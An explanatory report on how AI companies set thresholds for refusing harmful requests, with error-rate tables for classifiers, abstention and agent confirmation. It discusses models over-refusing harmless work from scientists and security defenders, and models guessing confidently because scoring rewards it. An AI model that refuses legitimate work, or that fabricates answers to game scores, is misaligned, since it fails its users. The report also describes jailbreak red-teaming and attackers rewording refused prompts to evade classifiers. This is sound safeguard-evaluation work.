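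EMIT's simple onboard screen can let doubtful pixels through because a more thorough cloud mask is applied on the ground. A simple screen on an AI model can let doubtful requests through only if a stronger check follows before the user receives the answer. Without that check, a miss cannot be corrected later, so the simple screen has to be strict.

Dust storms also have a close counterpart in AI screening, where virologists and security researchers ask harmless questions that look like harmful ones. If these questions made up 0.5% of all harmless requests, refusing all of them would raise the overall false-alarm rate by at most half a percentage point. A company that reported only the overall rate would hardly notice, so it should measure false alarms separately for the groups most likely to suffer them.

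Test results can make both kinds of screen look better than they are. Lee and colleagues labelled only pixels that a person could confidently call cloudy or clear, and Thompson and colleagues ignored clear pixels within ten pixels of a cloud. These are reasonable ways to get reliable labels, but they leave out the cases where a screen is most likely to make mistakes. A test set of plainly harmful and plainly harmless requests leaves out such cases too.

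The aerosol program can discard half of its clear pixels with little loss because their neighbours give almost the same information. This doesn't apply when a model refuses a harmless request, because an answer to somebody else's similar question doesn't help the person it refused.

Error rates that are acceptable for detecting clouds can also be too high for detecting rare harms, because a larger share of flags are false when the target is rare. If half of all pixels are cloudy, 95% of the pixels that EMIT's ground filter marks as cloudy really are. With the same error rates and 1% of requests harmful, 16% of flagged requests would be harmful.

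Finally, a cloud mask's error rates can change with the season, the ground or the instrument, but clouds don't adapt to a new threshold. People whose requests a model refuses can reword them until one gets through, so a miss rate measured before a company changes its threshold may not hold for long afterwards.

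## Refusing harmful requests to AI models

AI companies screen requests to their models for a few kinds of severe harm, mainly biological and chemical weapons and cyber attacks. The cost rule from the example screen still applies, but harmful requests are probably much rarer than 1 in 100, and the people who make them often disguise them. Researchers call a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards a jailbreak.

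Companies train the model to refuse harmful requests and add separate classifiers that check the request, the answer or both. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the classifiers Anthropic built for its Claude models. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model uses it to generate training examples. One classifier checks the request. Another scores the answer as the model writes it and cuts it off as soon as the score exceeds a threshold.

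When one high score is enough to stop an answer, long answers are more likely to be stopped by a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless passage in 10,000, and its errors were independent, it would cut off about 0.5% of harmless answers that were 50 passages long. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) average the scores of neighbouring words so that a single stray score doesn't end an answer.

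### What a flag can trigger

The company can respond to a high score in several ways besides refusing, and the harm from a false alarm depends on which response it chooses. Suppose answering a harmful request does 1,000 times as much harm as needlessly refusing a harmless one. The harms and benefits in the table below are invented, and the unit is the harm from one needless refusal.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Harm prevented if the request is harmful | Respond when the probability of harm exceeds |
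|---|---|---|---|
| Log the request for later study | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01% |
| Let a less capable model answer | 0.3 | 800 | 0.04% |
| Refuse | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Have a person review the account | 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Suspend the account | 500 | 2,000 | 20% |

Each threshold is the harm a false alarm causes divided by that harm plus the harm prevented. Suspending an account can prevent more than 1,000 units of harm because it also stops the user's later requests.

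Each of these thresholds compares one response with doing nothing. A company can log a request whatever else it does, but it has to choose between refusing and switching models. Compared with switching, refusing prevents 200 more units of harm when the request is harmful and causes 0.7 more when the user is harmless, so it is better only when the probability of harm is above 0.7/200.7, or 0.35%. A company with a weaker model available therefore intervenes more often, starting at a 0.04% probability of harm instead of 0.1%, but refuses less often.

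Anthropic uses this kind of fallback for Claude Fable 5, where a safeguard can switch the conversation to an Opus model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on that model, describes some less drastic responses. One set of classifiers monitors the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. If they look suspicious, the system pauses the answer while a second check decides whether it is harmful. A false alarm by the first check then only delays the answer briefly.

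OpenAI acts on whole accounts as well as single requests. It may monitor an account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for verified access, or suspend the account, sometimes after human review. It admits that acting on whole accounts is imprecise and may affect some people doing valuable defensive work.

### Two stages and a rare harm

When harmful requests are very rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks are harmless. Companies therefore often use two classifiers. An inexpensive one screens every request, and a more accurate one checks only those the first flags. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful. The first classifier catches 98% of them and flags 5% of the harmless requests. Of the requests passed to it, the second catches 95% of the harmful ones and flags 2% of the harmless ones.

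| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by stage one | 98 | 49,995 |
| Stopped by stage two | 93 | 1,000 |
| Let through by either stage | 7 | 998,900 |

The two stages together miss 7% of harmful requests and stop 0.1% of harmless ones. About one in 12 stopped requests is harmful, compared with one in 511 of the requests that stage one flags.

*Agentic Security (2026)*, a review of AI tools for testing computer security, derives the same result by multiplying likelihood ratios. Stage one's ratio is 0.98/0.05, or 19.6, and stage two's is 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. Together, flags from both stages multiply the odds that a request is harmful by 931, raising them from 1:9,999 to about 1:11.

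If the company refused everything that stage one flagged, it would catch five more harmful requests but refuse about 49,000 more harmless ones, so stage two is worth using unless a miss is at least about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Stage two also runs on only 5% of requests. If it costs 100 times as much to run as stage one, using both stages costs about 6% as much as running stage two on every request.

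*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini (2026)*, a paper on safeguards for Google's models, traces the method to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, which discarded most of the empty background with a first check that needed little computation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a flag at stage one leads only to a closer look, so stage one can flag far more requests than a company could reasonably refuse.

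Some systems instead send on only the cases that score close to the threshold. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM? (2025)* tests this with margins of 0.05 and 0.15 on either side. In principle, a wider margin takes more compute and misses fewer cases, but on four of the five datasets it changed F1 by only a few thousandths. On the fifth, a toxic-language dataset, the threshold was 0.15, so the wider margin covered every score from 0 to 0.30 and sent most cases on to the last stage. A fixed margin is also unsuitable for severe harms, which call for very low thresholds. With a threshold of 0.001, a margin of 0.15 would include nearly all requests.

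### When the stages make the same mistakes

The figures for the two stages are exact if the company measured stage two's error rates on requests that stage one had flagged. If it measured them on ordinary requests, multiplying the rates assumes that the stages err independently, meaning that a harmless request that fools stage one is no more likely than any other harmless request to fool stage two, and likewise for harmful requests.

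The two stages' mistakes are often not independent, because a harmless request, such as a toxicology student's question, can look dangerous to both classifiers. In the worst case, all of the 2% of harmless requests that stage two would flag are among the 5% that stage one flags. The system then stops about 20,000 harmless requests, instead of the 1,000 it would stop if the mistakes were independent. *Agentic Security* considers a second stage that sometimes repeats the first one's mistake. If it did this for 10% of the harmless requests it received, the system would stop about 5,900 of them. If it did this for all of them, stage two would not reduce the number of harmless requests stopped.

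Shared misses do less damage in this design because the system stops a request only if both stages flag it. If the two harmful requests that stage one misses were among the five that stage two would miss, five would get through instead of seven.

When either of two layers can stop a request on its own, as with a model trained to refuse and a separate classifier, it is dangerous for both to miss the same requests. Suppose the first layer misses 2% of harmful requests and the second misses 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.1% of harmful requests get past both. If the second layer misses every request that the first misses, 2% get past both, 20 times as many.

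Developers therefore try to make their layers make different mistakes. For this reason, OpenAI trains its classifiers separately from training its models to refuse dangerous biology requests. *Agentic Security* warns against using the same model with different prompts for both stages, which it calls "one detector with extra latency".

Cunningham and colleagues measured the overlap among the scores of a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations, and two text classifiers, which are language models that read the text. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to jailbreak the model, the probe's scores correlated less with the main text classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also let through fewer attacks than using either alone. But the team chose the weights for the combination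 on the same test data, so the measured gain may be somewhat too large.

### Anthropic's published error rates

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues tested classifiers that detect chemical weapons content, using types of jailbreak they had left out of the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the jailbreaks without the classifiers and 95% with them. On 5,000 random conversations from Anthropic's public chat service, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. According to *Exstill (2026)*, a paper on processors for AI models, Anthropic first deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

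The subject matter affects the false-alarm rate. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to a different list of forbidden content, the rate on the chat service was about 1.74%, more than four times the rate for chemical weapons.

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, all covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They paid people to look for jailbreaks and counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

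| Design | Computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Share of live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a text classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

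Replacing the small classifier with a probe saves a lot of computing. In the third design, the small classifier used about a third as much computing per exchange as the larger one, but it read every exchange, while the larger one read about 10%. The small classifier therefore accounted for about 77% of the computing. A probe adds almost none, because it uses activations the model has already computed.

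There is less evidence that the last design is safer. At the first design's rate, testers would have found about four high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts on average, but they would still have had roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The payments and some of the questions also changed between tests.

The last design ran on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, meaning its decisions didn't affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. In a million requests, that is about 55,000 sent on and 500 refused, similar to the worked example. The 500 would include any harmful requests the system correctly stopped, so if 100 in a million were harmful, at least 400 of the refusals would be false alarms.

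Cunningham and colleagues compare the new design's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but most of the drop may have other causes. Their own version of the old design refused only 0.073% of live requests, and the two studies used different thresholds and lists of forbidden content.

The second stage in the last design also uses the probe's score. It adds the probe's score, with a weight of 0.55, to the text classifier's score, with a weight of 0.45. Both scores are logarithms of odds, so adding them with nearly equal weights ranks exchanges almost the same way as multiplying the odds. When the probe's score is very high, the system therefore refuses the request at a lower text classifier score.

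### OpenAI's published error rates

The first stage of OpenAI's two-stage monitor screens for topic rather than harm. In the version that *Exstill* describes for GPT-5 in 2025, a fast classifier checked whether the content was about biology, and a reasoning model then determined whether the user could see the response. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a similar monitor for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Because the first stage sends on many harmless requests from students and scientists, the false-alarm rate depends almost entirely on the second.

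OpenAI reports that, on a test set it deliberately made difficult, Astra's reasoning monitor performs about as well as GPT-5.5's. OpenAI gives more detail about the other layers. The first four rows below show OpenAI's tests of the model without its monitors. The last two show tests that SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, ran on the model with safeguards.

| Biology test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
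|---|---|---|
| Severe-risk requests handled safely | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use requests handled safely | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Severe-risk jailbreaks refused | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Harmless requests answered without over-refusal | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Requests SecureBio wanted refused: refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests: allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

("Dual-use" requests are ones whose answers could serve either legitimate research or a weapon.)

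A model's measured miss rate depends on the test. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on about 6% of severe-risk requests in one test and 90% in another, which consisted of jailbreaks that other models had generated specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra failed on only 0.2% of OpenAI's severe-risk requests, but with all its safeguards it still answered 17% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. Part of that difference may come from disagreement about which requests are harmful.

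Astra is stricter than Sol in both sets of tests. In SecureBio's tests, it refused 16.7 percentage points more of the requests it was supposed to refuse and 3.7 points more of the harmless ones. If one biology request in 100 were harmful, the extra refusals would be worthwhile only if a miss was more than about 22 times as bad as a false alarm. If one in 10,000 were harmful, a miss would have to be more than about 2,200 times as bad. Both figures assume that the test requests resemble real ones, but test writers usually choose harder cases.

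Companies often use the same protections for several models. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same safeguards against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5. But a numerical threshold set for one model may not suit another. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

### Error limits instead of a cost ratio

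Neither of the two papers on Anthropic's classifiers sets a threshold from a cost ratio, and OpenAI's account of Astra's safeguards doesn't give one either. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding three limits on false alarms:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more refusals on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, for conversations with several turns;
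- at most 5% false alarms on single questions from WildChat;
- at most 5 percentage points more refusals on OR-Bench, a test made of harmless requests that look harmful.

This is also a Neyman-Pearson approach, but it caps false alarms instead of misses, so the company accepts whatever miss rate results. In their third design, Cunningham and colleagues set the first-stage threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and the second-stage threshold so that the larger classifier alone would flag 0.1% of WildChat.

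A cap on false alarms is easy to check and protects ordinary users. But the cap would stay the same if the harm from a miss became ten times worse, whereas the cost rule would lower the threshold. A company that uses a cap should therefore revise it whenever a new model could do more damage.

Suppose 100 in every million requests are jailbreak attempts like those in the test. Using Anthropic's 2025 classifiers would stop about 81 more of them and refuse about 3,800 more harmless requests, so the classifiers are worthwhile if a miss is at least 47 times as bad as a needless refusal. If only ten in a million are jailbreak attempts, a miss has to be at least 470 times as bad. The ratio implied by the threshold would be higher than these averages, because as the threshold falls, each extra catch brings more false alarms than the last.

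One missed request is rarely enough to build a weapon that could kill many people, so a ratio of 470 may not be as low as it seems for such weapons. OpenAI writes that it is less concerned about a single response getting through, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help with several steps. In a model that Sharma and colleagues call illustrative, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a weapon took ten steps and the chances were independent, the attacker would get all ten detailed answers only 0.6% of the time. The model is probably too optimistic, because it allows one attempt per step and a determined attacker would make many.

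OpenAI describes its aim for GPT-5.6 in words, not numbers: to make malicious use at scale harder while still allowing everyday security work. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether the company would accept 50 or 50,000 needless refusals to stop one attack. If companies published even a rough range for this trade-off, outsiders could compare it with their models' error rates.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

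Two public tests established the usual method. XSTest, from 2023, contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench, from 2024, contains about 80,000 harmless prompts that look risky, which language models produced by rewriting harmful ones. It also includes 600 toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything.

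Besides using benchmarks like OR-Bench, developers now measure refusals on ordinary traffic and on harmless questions from a single field. The three kinds of test measure different things, so their results can't go into one ranking. A model could refuse 5% of OR-Bench prompts and almost none of its users' requests, because few users write prompts like those in OR-Bench.

Testing on ordinary traffic shows how often a typical user is needlessly refused, but a low overall rate can hide a higher one among scientists. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

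Refusal results from 2026 differ between models, even within one company. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. In July, it reported that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. OpenAI warns that some of the high safety scores of GPT-6 Luna, the smallest GPT-6 model, may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too.

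OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that, in general safety tests, Astra handled harmful requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones. In the biology tests, however, over-refusal doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. A company's overall figure can therefore improve while its service gets worse for the people most affected by its strictest safeguards.

The grading method also affects the measured over-refusal rate. SecureBio counted a response as a refusal if it didn't substantively answer the question, even if it was polite and several paragraphs long. Counting only responses with phrases such as "I can't help with that" would give a lower rate for the same model.

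### The cost to researchers and defenders

The main objection to strict thresholds is that they most hinder people whose work reduces the same risks, such as virologists and security engineers. An engineer, for example, often has to show that attackers could exploit a flaw before anyone will pay to repair it. If needlessly refusing these users does 50 times as much harm as an ordinary false alarm, the threshold for refusing them should be almost 50 times as high.

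OpenAI reports that the standard safeguards limited Astra to completing 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a harmless demonstration that a flaw is real, and 7.4% of tasks in red-teaming, where defenders simulate an attack on a system.

Companies can reduce false alarms by changing what they forbid. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 5 let any user look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, because checking one's own code is a normal part of development. The safeguards still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which companies distribute software, because attackers are more likely to need such searches. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on Anthropic's report about the model, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that 5% of tasks on the FrontierBench benchmark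 triggered the model's safety classifiers, down from 42%, with little change in measured resistance to attack. He adds that the new rule favours companies that share only compiled programs, since anyone can use the model to search published source code for flaws.

### Verified access

A second reply to the objection is to set different thresholds for different people. OpenAI lets security researchers apply for a version of its service called Daybreak Blue, and life-science organizations can apply for a similar programme in biology. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program and also releases one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. The stricter version, Claude Fable, is for general use.

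Verifying users works by lowering the prevalence of harmful requests. Suppose a request from the general public has a 2% chance of being harmful, and a company refuses anything above 0.1%. If vetted users are 100 times less likely to intend harm, the odds of harm fall from 1:49 to 1:4,900, a probability of about 0.02%. The company should then answer, and can do so without becoming more tolerant of risk, because the threshold is still 0.1%.

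The same reasoning can justify more caution. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests when its systems have flagged a user as potentially high-risk.

With Daybreak Blue, Astra's completion rate rose from 2.4% to 92% for proof-of-concept exploits and from 7.4% to 76.9% for red-teaming. Some restrictions remain. Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the advanced cyber requests in a separate test, which included some requests the programme isn't meant to allow. These results show that OpenAI can relax its safeguards selectively, but they don't measure how many legitimate defenders get approval, how long they wait, or how many attackers OpenAI approves by mistake.

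Stolen accounts limit how much vetting can help. If thieves made one in 1,000 of the requests from vetted accounts, the average chance of harm couldn't fall below 0.1%, even if all the real owners were honest. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue, and it continues to monitor vetted users.

Vetting also takes time, which defenders may not have during an attack. Mowshowitz writes that, as he understands the reports, the AI company Hugging Face tried to respond to a break-in with the ordinary commercial version of Claude, without an exemption through the Cyber Verification Program. He blames Hugging Face, but many organizations won't know they need an exemption until they are under attack, and a programme that relies on advance applications will miss them unless it has a fast emergency route. OpenAI's biology programme also excludes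 independent biologists because it is for organizations, although the company's cyber programme accepts individuals too.

### Partial answers and safe completions

A model can also answer part of a request. Someone who asks how a toxin works might get an explanation of its effects and treatment without instructions for producing it. OpenAI has used a version of this approach, called "safe completions", since releasing GPT-5 in 2025. The training rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within the safety rules, instead of teaching it to choose between full help and refusal. The model therefore has to judge whether its answer would be dangerous, which may be easier than guessing why someone is asking.

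The cost rule applies to a partial answer as it does to a switch to a weaker model. Suppose a partial answer is 30% less useful to a harmless user than a full answer, and prevents 80% of the harm a malicious user would do with the full one. With the earlier costs, it is the best choice when the probability of harm is between 0.04% and 0.35%. If it prevented only half of the harm, that range would shrink to between 0.06% and 0.14%. If it prevented 30% or less, the company should always either answer in full or refuse. A partial answer is therefore useful only if it reduces harm by a larger percentage than it reduces usefulness.

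That condition seems realistic for many biology questions, where a student needs the principle but an attacker needs exact quantities and conditions. It is less realistic in cybersecurity, where a defender may need the same working exploit as an attacker, so verified access is probably the better remedy there.

The evidence for safe completions comes mostly from OpenAI and doesn't isolate their effect. Astra scored as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's general safety tests, but both models had safe-completion training, and Astra also had new training against jailbreaks. The main safety measure counts a response as safe if it contains nothing the rules forbid, so a flat refusal also counts as safe. OpenAI measures helpfulness separately, and the two measures together are better evidence than either alone.

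Neither measure shows how much help a malicious user could get from many permitted answers. SecureBio noted in its assessment of Sol that responses other than refusals varied substantially in risk. A better test would have experts score each partial answer for both its usefulness to a legitimate researcher and the help it would give an attacker. These scores would supply the figures the cost rule needs.

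## Withholding an answer or asking before acting

A model can also do harm when the request is innocent, by giving a wrong answer or taking an action the user didn't want. The case to detect is then the model's own mistake, so the threshold depends on how likely the model is to be wrong.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, silence earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If q is the probability that the answer is right, answering earns q − (1 − q) × L on average. This is above zero when

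q > L / (1 + L)

If a designer wants the model to answer only when its confidence exceeds t, the penalty for a wrong answer should be L = t/(1 − t). The table shows the average score for answering at three confidence levels.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model is 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
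| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer when the penalty is 3 and stay silent when it is 9.

The cost rule for harmful requests gives the same result when L is the cost ratio. The model should abstain when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1/(1 + L), which is 10% when the penalty L is 9. Chow's rule is equivalent if each error has a loss of 1 and each declined question has a loss of 1 − t.

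The right penalty depends on how people will use the answer. Making up the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm, but making up the weight limit of a lift could kill someone.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a major reason why models state falsehoods confidently instead of admitting that they don't know. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contained factual errors.

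According to Kalai and colleagues, the errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as the birthday of a little-known person, follow no pattern a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to make up at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives. Later training could teach the model to withhold answers, but developers compare models using tests that score a withheld answer as a failure.

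Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Score per 100 questions with no penalty | 20.6 | 16.0 |
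| Score per 100 questions with a penalty of 1 | −56.2 | −4.8 |

The model that gives nearly four times as many wrong answers wins on accuracy. Any penalty above about 0.08 would reverse the ranking.

Kalai and colleagues propose that existing tests state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and hold back when it isn't. (The 2025 version gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which is a mistake. The 2026 version uses the correct figure of 3.)

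The argument's arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of the problem it explains. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause false answers. A developer can penalize wrong answers in training whatever the public tests reward, and OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it is less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA. Neither paper tests whether models guess less when trained under different grading rules.

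Human preferences may matter as much as tests. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A model can learn from those ratings to sound sure, even if every benchmark penalizes errors.

Stating the penalty also makes the test less like ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues concede. People rarely tell a model how bad a wrong answer would be. A model might follow a stated penalty of 9 perfectly and still fail to recognize that a question about a drug dose calls for the same penalty.

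### Following a stated threshold

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to test whether Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 would adjust to stated confidence thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, where a wrong answer lost 3 and 9 points respectively, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. At the 0.9 threshold, this means that fewer than 90% of the answers each model gave were right, though it had been told to answer only when it was more than 90% sure.

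The same experiment tried a simple confidence signal, which was whether the model agreed with itself. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were not, the system abstained. These are the results per 100 questions when the prompt did not mention a penalty, with the number of wrong answers calculated from the published scores:

| Model | Right answers, without and with the check | Wrong answers, without and with the check |
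|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 and 61 | 28 and 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 and 42 | 44 and 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 and 36 | 47 and 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 and 34 | 30 and 20 |

For GPT-5, the check withheld 7 right answers and 30 wrong ones. It improved every model's score at a penalty of 1 but reduced every model's accuracy, which supports the claim that judging models by accuracy discourages developers from adopting methods like this.

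At a penalty of 1, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18. The consistency check alone raised it to 0.28, and the two together raised it to 0.30. For Grok 4, stating the penalty worked about as well as the check.

Agreement among repeated answers is a useful signal because a model that lacks a fact often makes up a different answer each time. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes this pattern as a sign that the model has no stable belief about the answer. The signal fails when a model has learned something false and consistently repeats it. Measuring agreement also requires at least two answers to every question.

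Asking the model how confident it is takes less computing, but the results have been poor. In mid-2025, most models had a calibration error above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, according to Kalai and colleagues. Newer models may do better. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence from Kapoor and colleagues (2024) that fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, can improve the confidence that models express in words.

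### Questions without an answer

AbstentionBench tests the more basic ability to recognize that a question has no definite answer. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The benchmark's 20 datasets include more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models without using a numerical confidence signal. Another language model judged whether each reply withheld a definite answer. Its judgments agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

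Performance ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a medical dataset. Larger models did barely better than smaller ones. In two comparisons, models trained to reason step by step abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science questions. Letting one of them reason longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

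The reasoning models often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their working. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem has a solution but often fail to abstain when it doesn't. If so, the model already has some of the information needed for a threshold, and the difficulty is getting it to act on that information.

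Training seems to explain part of that difficulty. Kirichenko and colleagues followed the Tülu 3 family of models through successive stages of training. Abstention mostly improved while the models learned from example answers and human preferences, then got worse when they learned from automatically checked answers to mathematics problems and similar tasks. That stage rewards a correct final answer, which fits the theory that models guess because guessing is rewarded, but the incentive then comes from training as well as from public tests.

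A prompt listing situations in which the model should hold back made it abstain more often, without many more needless abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that prompting solves the underlying problem. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are well behind those of late 2026, so the rate of failures to abstain may have changed.

Models given the same permission to abstain can produce very different results. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, published in July 2026, tested 57 models on 200 invented names of bacterial species and told them they could reply "NA" if they didn't know a species. Across all models, 66% of replies were "NA" and 33.6% assigned properties to nonexistent species. GPT-5-nano made up an answer 0.5% of the time, and Llama 3.2 3B 92% of the time. Because every name was invented, the figures measure only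 misses, and a model that always replied "NA" would have had a perfect score.

### Checking an answer against the evidence

Another possible signal comes from a separate model that compares an answer with its sources. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested this on scientific claims (SciFact) and yes/no/maybe biomedical questions (PubMedQA). Six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, broke each claim or question into conditions that had to hold. A smaller model then estimated how strongly each sentence of evidence supported or contradicted each condition. The confidence score was the largest gap between support and contradiction for any essential condition, and the system abstained if that gap was too small.

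Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that abstaining substantially reduces errors at moderate coverage, often halving them. Their own results table contradicts this for PubMedQA:

| Model | Error rate when answering everything | Error rate when answering 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 44.0% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.5% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek | 56.0% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0% | 61.9% |
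| Mistral Large | 62.5% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 65.6% |

All six did worse after withholding the fifth of their answers with the lowest confidence. With Flan-T5, about 65% of the withheld answers were right, compared with 56% of all its answers. One possible reason is that the confidence score uses only the strongest condition, so a system can appear confident when the evidence settles one condition and leaves the others open. Withholding many more answers may still reduce errors, but the system would then answer few questions.

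On SciFact, the error rate fell from about 60% to 51% at 80% coverage, but the dataset as used in this test seems faulty. A version of the system that always replied "not enough information" was right every time, and one that had to give a definite answer was never right. This implies that every claim in the test had the same correct label, so the test can't show whether the signal separates well-supported claims from false ones.

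No threshold works well on a confidence score that is a poor guide to correctness. Before using any score, a developer should check on held-out questions that the answers the system would withhold are wrong more often than the rest.

### When an agent should ask first

An AI agent that can run commands and change files has a third option besides acting and holding back, which is to ask the user. Suppose an unauthorized deletion costs 500 minutes of work and answering a question costs the user half a minute. If the user always spots a mistake, asking pays when

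p × 500 > 0.5

or when the probability p that the user doesn't want the deletion exceeds 0.001. This is the lower threshold for deferral, with the user as the reviewer.

The threshold rises if someone can undo the action:

| What happens after a mistaken deletion | Average loss | Ask when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The files are gone | 500 minutes | 0.1% |
| A backup restores them in 5 minutes, but fails one time in ten | 54.5 minutes | 0.9% |
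| A backup always restores them in 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10% |
| One command restores them in 20 seconds | 0.33 minutes | Never |

Most of the loss in the second row comes from the small chance that the backup fails. An agent can often ask fewer questions if it first makes an action reversible, for example by moving files to a temporary folder instead of deleting them. A mistake can then be undone only if someone notices it before the folder is emptied.

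Small risks add up over a long task. If an agent takes 200 actions, each with an independent 0.09% chance of being an unwanted deletion, the chance of at least one unwanted deletion is 1 − 0.9991^200, or 16.5%. No action reaches the 0.1% threshold, so the agent would never ask. Never asking is still better on average, because the expected loss from deletions is 90 minutes, while asking 200 times would take 100 minutes.

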